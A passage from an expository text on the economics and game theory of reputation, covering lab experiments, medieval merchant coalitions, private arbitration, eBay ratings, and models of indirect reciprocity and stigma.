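| --- | --- | --- | --- |
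| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | Same partner throughout | 55 |
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | Strangers, no information | 8 |
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | Strangers, with the partner's last action or last average payoff | Under 20 |
| Camera and Casari | 14 | Strangers, no information | 24 |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | Strangers, no information | 60 |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | Everyone's actions listed without names | 59 |
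| Camera and Casari | 4 | Strangers who could pay to fine a partner | 74 |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | Everyone's actions listed with names | 82 |

Strangers can cooperate, but their cooperation depends on both small groups and generous payoffs. Small groups alone weren't enough when Duffy and Ochs cut their groups to six, and cooperation among strangers stayed low. When they switched a cooperative group from fixed partners to random ones partway through a session, cooperation collapsed almost at once.

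The students weren't all selfish. In three sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked players how many of the other 13 people would have to cooperate before they would too. Between 50 and 79 per cent gave a number rather than refusing to cooperate at all, but the typical answer was eight. Once a few people defected, most of the rest no longer expected enough cooperation to join in.

Listing actions without names did not raise cooperation, although it let everyone react to a defection at once, which should have strengthened the threat of punishment. Listing them with names raised cooperation a great deal. Players seem to have used the names mostly to punish people who had defected against them, rather than to enforce cooperation across the group. They became about 36 percentage points less likely to cooperate with someone who had defected against them, and only about 12 points less likely to cooperate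 after a defection anywhere in the group. Camera and Casari report that the average player tended to ignore how a partner had treated other people. In a group of four, each player met the same person every third round on average, so players had frequent chances to retaliate.

Fines also worked partly by containing the damage from defection. A player could spend 5 points to take 10 from a partner, and cooperators did this in 58 per cent of their encounters with defectors. Those who did cooperated in the next round 76 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who didn't. Fining the defector seems to have replaced the urge to take revenge on the next partner. The fines themselves used up part of the benefit, so the share of possible gains that players captured rose only from 60 to 65 per cent.

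### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants based in North Africa, known as the Maghribi traders, sent goods to agents around the Mediterranean. An agent sold the goods and was supposed to send back the proceeds, but could easily lie about the price. Many of the traders' letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Cairo. Avner Greif used them to argue, in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) and later work, that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, shared news of misconduct, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. In Greif's best-known case, from about 1055, traders as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with an agent in Jerusalem whom they suspected of embezzlement, until the agent compensated the victim.

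Greif's theory also explains why a merchant would turn away an agent who had cheated somebody else. Suppose each job has a 20 per cent chance of ending each month for reasons unrelated to conduct. An honest agent finds a new job immediately, and a known cheat never does. If cheating gains an agent 6 and δ is 0.9, an agent with a clean record stays honest for a profit of 0.67 a month, as in the earlier table of prices. A known cheat has only the present job to lose, so their effective δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and they need 2.33 a month to stay honest. The merchant therefore has reason to avoid the cheat, even without anger or loyalty, because the cheat costs more to keep honest.

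Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2012). They argued that none of Greif's cases showed that a coalition existed, and that the traders did business with outsiders and took disputes to court. Greif replied in the same year, in *The Maghribi traders: a reappraisal?*, that most of their court cases came from legally required procedures that had nothing to do with agents, and that courts had played only a marginal part in keeping agents honest.

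Both sides accept that a trader's good name mattered. They disagree about whether a closed group punished cheats together and how much courts contributed. The letters can hardly settle whether the punishment was collective, because merchants who individually avoided a suspected cheat would have left much the same letters as a coalition that had agreed to avoid him. Better evidence would be merchants turning down honest outsiders, or refusing to hire a cheat even when hiring him would have been profitable.

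### Judges without police

At the Champagne fairs in medieval France, merchants from distant cities might trade once and never meet again. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled how a private judge with no power to seize goods could have kept them honest. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to check whether the other has any unpaid judgments. A trader who is cheated can complain only if they paid for this check. The judge then awards damages, and if the cheat doesn't pay, records this for the next trader who asks.

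Suppose a check costs 1, so that honest trade is worth 9 a month, and the judge awards a victim 18 in damages. A cheat who refuses to pay loses all future trade, so paying is better if

9δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 18,

which means δ must be at least two thirds. Cheating gained only 6, so a trader who expects to pay the damages won't cheat. An award of 8 would also deter cheating, and a cheat would pay it if δ was at least 0.47.

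The rule about complaints also gives traders a reason to keep paying for checks. Without it, they would stop paying once nobody cheated, and cheating would become profitable again. In the model, a trader who skips the check has no right to complain, and their partner cheats them, so everyone keeps paying. The model shows that such a system could work, but not that the fairs relied on one. Edwards and Ogilvie, who also studied the fairs, stress that the counts of Champagne and other authorities provided courts that could enforce contracts.

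Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes New York diamond dealers who settled their disputes before their own club's arbitrators. The club kept a judgment secret if the loser paid. Otherwise, it displayed the loser's picture in its trading hall and informed diamond exchanges in other countries. Her *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001) describes similar arrangements among American cotton merchants and mills, whose associations expelled members for ignoring an arbitration award and told the rest of the trade.

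These clubs have much of what Kandori's theory requires. Membership is a label, arbitrators decide whose fault a failure was, and a dealer who made an honest mistake can pay and keep a good reputation. Arbitration also removes most of the uncertainty that is so damaging in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model. But a newcomer without a sponsor, or with enemies in the club, may never get the label.

### What a good name earns online

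Buyers on a site such as eBay usually know nothing about a seller except the ratings that earlier customers left. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what those ratings are worth by working with an established dealer in old postcards. The dealer sold matched lots, some under the usual name and others under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 per cent more for the lots sold under the established name. The same person sold and shipped everything, so differences in the goods or the service can't explain this.

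An 8 per cent premium on a batch of hinges that sells for 30 is 2.4. At δ = 0.9, a supplier who gains 6 by cheating and then starts again under a new name loses more than 6 only if it takes at least four months to command the premium again. The premium alone may therefore be too small to deter a supplier who can rebuild a reputation quickly.

In a second experiment, buyers paid no less to sellers using the new names with one or two negative ratings than to those using new names with none. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction. A typical seller's weekly sales were growing by about 5 per cent before the first negative rating and shrinking by about 8 per cent after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less harm.

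One study looked at prices for new sellers, and the other at sales by sellers who already had a record to lose. Cabral and Hortaçsu's evidence is less direct because they didn't assign the ratings. Trouble at home, for example, may cause a seller to ship late, earn a bad rating and list fewer goods. Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers were more likely to leave the site when their reputation was low, and that sellers collected unusually many negative ratings just before leaving, which fits the theory of a known last deal.

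### When a new name is free

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed online communities where a cheat can discard a bad record by registering again, much as a supplier can move on to a buyer who hasn't heard about its past. The community therefore has to treat every newcomer with some suspicion, including the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick showed that no arrangement can do much better than this while new names are free.

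An entry fee deters cheating with less waste than small first orders. At δ = 0.9, a supplier who gains 6 by cheating must lose at least 6.67 next month to be deterred. Buyers can impose this loss by limiting a newcomer's first order to a third of the normal size, but the buyer then loses 6.67 of trade as well. If the newcomer instead pays a fee of 6.67 and then trades normally, the newcomer is no worse off and the buyer loses nothing. However, a fee can keep out honest people who have little money. Friedman and Resnick's other solution is for an intermediary to give each person a single permanent name without revealing who they are.

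### Scores that flatter sellers

Ratings are often so uniformly high that buyers learn little from them. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), found that the average eBay seller's ratings were more than 99 per cent positive. Many disappointed buyers leave no rating, so Nosko and Tadelis instead counted positive ratings as a share of all sales. In an experiment, eBay showed sellers with a high share more prominently to some buyers, and those buyers were more likely to come back to eBay.

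In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's example, a phone seller kept a high score because many lies went undetected, and they also work out how such a seller would exploit the score. If buyers catch one lie in five, the score overstates the seller's honesty most when the seller admits to about 31 per cent of defects, which produces a score of about 69 per cent. In their model, when the score adjusts slowly, the seller does at least as well by keeping it at one well-chosen level as by repeatedly building it up through honesty and running it down through lies. Cycles are more profitable when demand is seasonal, because the seller can build up the score in quiet months and use it up before the holidays. Alternating between long honest and dishonest periods can also be more profitable if switching is costly.

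This differs from the cycles that theorists found for buyers who see only a seller's last few deals. Those buyers reason about what the seller will do next, while the buyers here take the score at face value. A site can reduce the seller's advantage by encouraging complaints or telling buyers how many problems go unreported.

### Ratings or certificates?

Sellers can also pay an independent expert to vouch for the goods. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, examined 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon trading cards, whose value depends on their condition. Sellers had paid a grading company to certify the card in 4 per cent of listings, described its condition without proof in 33 per cent, and made no claim in the rest. Certificates were more common for expensive cards and for sellers with weaker ratings. Sellers with strong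 ratings relied more on their own word, and buyers paid them more for it.

Their model explains this pattern by the future business a liar would lose. Suppose a card would be worth $100 in top condition and nothing otherwise, and buyers think that 30 per cent of cards without any claim are in top condition. Such a card sells for $30, so a believable lie gains the seller $70. If a false description would cost the seller $50 in future business, buyers can fully trust the description only for cards worth up to 50/0.7, or about $71. If a certificate costs $20, the seller does better to certify a good card when it is worth more than $100. Between $71 and $100, buyers partly believe the seller and pay a discounted price.

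The data fit the model's main prediction that the value at which sellers switch to certificates rises with their reputation. But sellers chose their own signals, so other differences between them may account for part of the pattern. The model also doesn't explain why certified cards sold for less when the seller had a better reputation.

### Judging someone who refuses to help

Community enforcement requires people to turn cheats away, and an onlooker may mistake the refusal for bad conduct. Biologists and economists study this problem in models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help others to earn a good reputation, which brings them help from third parties later. In the standard model, people meet in random pairs, and one can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. In the supplier example, sending sound goods instead of junk costs 6 and is worth 18 to the buyer.

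Suppose observers rate anyone who helps as good and anyone who refuses as bad, whatever the reason. If traders refuse to help those in bad standing, each refusal leaves the refuser in bad standing too. With even a few mistakes, half of all traders end up in bad standing in the long run, much as two tit for tat players end up cooperating half the time.

A selfish trader wouldn't refuse to help a known cheat. Each trader is equally likely to be the giver or the receiver, so on average a trader receives once between two turns as giver. That makes a good name worth 18, so the trader would give up 6 to keep it, and cheats would go unpunished.

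Observers must therefore consider whom the trader refused. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes eight rules, called the leading eight, that sustain cooperation. All of them treat helping a good person as good and refusing one as bad. A person in good standing can refuse a bad person and keep that standing, and a person in bad standing can recover by helping someone good. The rules differ on harder questions, such as whether helping a bad person is itself bad.

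Under one of the eight, known as stern judging, it is. People stay in good standing by helping the good and refusing the bad, and any other choice gives them a bad name. If observers misjudge a share μ of all acts, a share 1 − μ of traders is in good standing at any time. Helping a good person raises the chance of a good name from μ to 1 − μ, so it pays when

18(1 − 2μ) > 6,

which holds as long as observers misjudge fewer than one act in three. Earlier theory mostly dealt with errors so rare that nearly everyone was in good standing. Glynatsi and colleagues derive exact conditions that apply at any error rate.

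### When observers disagree

These conditions assume that everybody shares the same opinion of everybody else. Suppose instead that each trader wrongly thinks ill of 1 per cent of the others, and that different traders make different mistakes. An observer using stern judging will condemn a trader who refuses to help someone the observer likes, which happens about 1 per cent of the time, and a trader who helps someone the observer dislikes, which happens another 1 per cent of the time. Bad opinions therefore double to 2 per cent, then to about 4, and keep rising until a trader is as likely to have a bad name as a good one. Reputations then become worthless, even though everyone follows the rule correctly.

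Joshua Plotkin, who studies the mathematics of cooperation at the University of Pennsylvania, told the online magazine Templeton Ideas that cooperation can thrive only when people share the same information. Gossip, arbitrators and public ratings help them do so. When information differs, Plotkin's rule is "look twice, forgive once". An observer who sees a bad act checks a second act and condemns the person only if that is also bad. In the example, if the two acts are unrelated, the chance of a wrong opinion after two looks is 2 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.04 per cent, so mistaken opinions die out instead of spreading.

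Under this rule, a trader who cheats at random half the time would still pass three times in four. But Plotkin explains that endless forgiveness would make everyone look good, and cheats could then exploit the whole community. In the models, observers could remember up to ten acts, but remembering more acts often made things worse. Plotkin acknowledges that the work doesn't yet distinguish minor from serious offences, and that the researchers have not tested the rule in the field.

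### How long should a bad mark last?

A record that is erased too easily stops deterring cheating. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies the smallest possible record. Each person makes two deals, one as a newcomer and one as an established trader. A newcomer who cheats a cooperating partner gets a mark that only the next partner sees. Honest types cooperate with anyone who has no mark, and opportunists always cheat in their second deal, so the only open question is whether opportunists cooperate in their first.

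If opportunists have the supplier's gain from cheating, g = 0.6, none of them cooperate when honest types make up less than 37.5 per cent of the population, and all of them cooperate when honest types make up at least half. In between, an opportunist's choice depends on ℓ, the loss from being cheated. If 45 per cent of the population are honest types, opportunists cooperate if their ℓ is below about 0.69, so one with the supplier's ℓ of 0.8 would cheat.

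When the temptation is stronger, the outcome depends on what people expect. If g is 2 and 55 per cent of people are honest types, either all opportunists or none may cooperate in their first deal. If people expect more than 45 per cent of opportunists to cooperate, more opportunists find it worthwhile until all do, but if people expect a smaller share, cooperation among opportunists disappears. If honest types make up 60 per cent, this tipping point falls to 24 per cent, so a community that starts out pessimistic is more likely to reach cooperation.

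Li and Lukyanov also let some marks disappear before the next deal. This makes cheating more attractive, and if every mark disappears, all opportunists cheat. Their result doesn't contradict Plotkin's, because in their model only real cheating leaves a mark, while Plotkin's observers often condemn people by mistake. A website that posts every angry review therefore has more reason to let old ones expire than a diamond club has to take down a cheat's name after its arbitrators have heard both sides.
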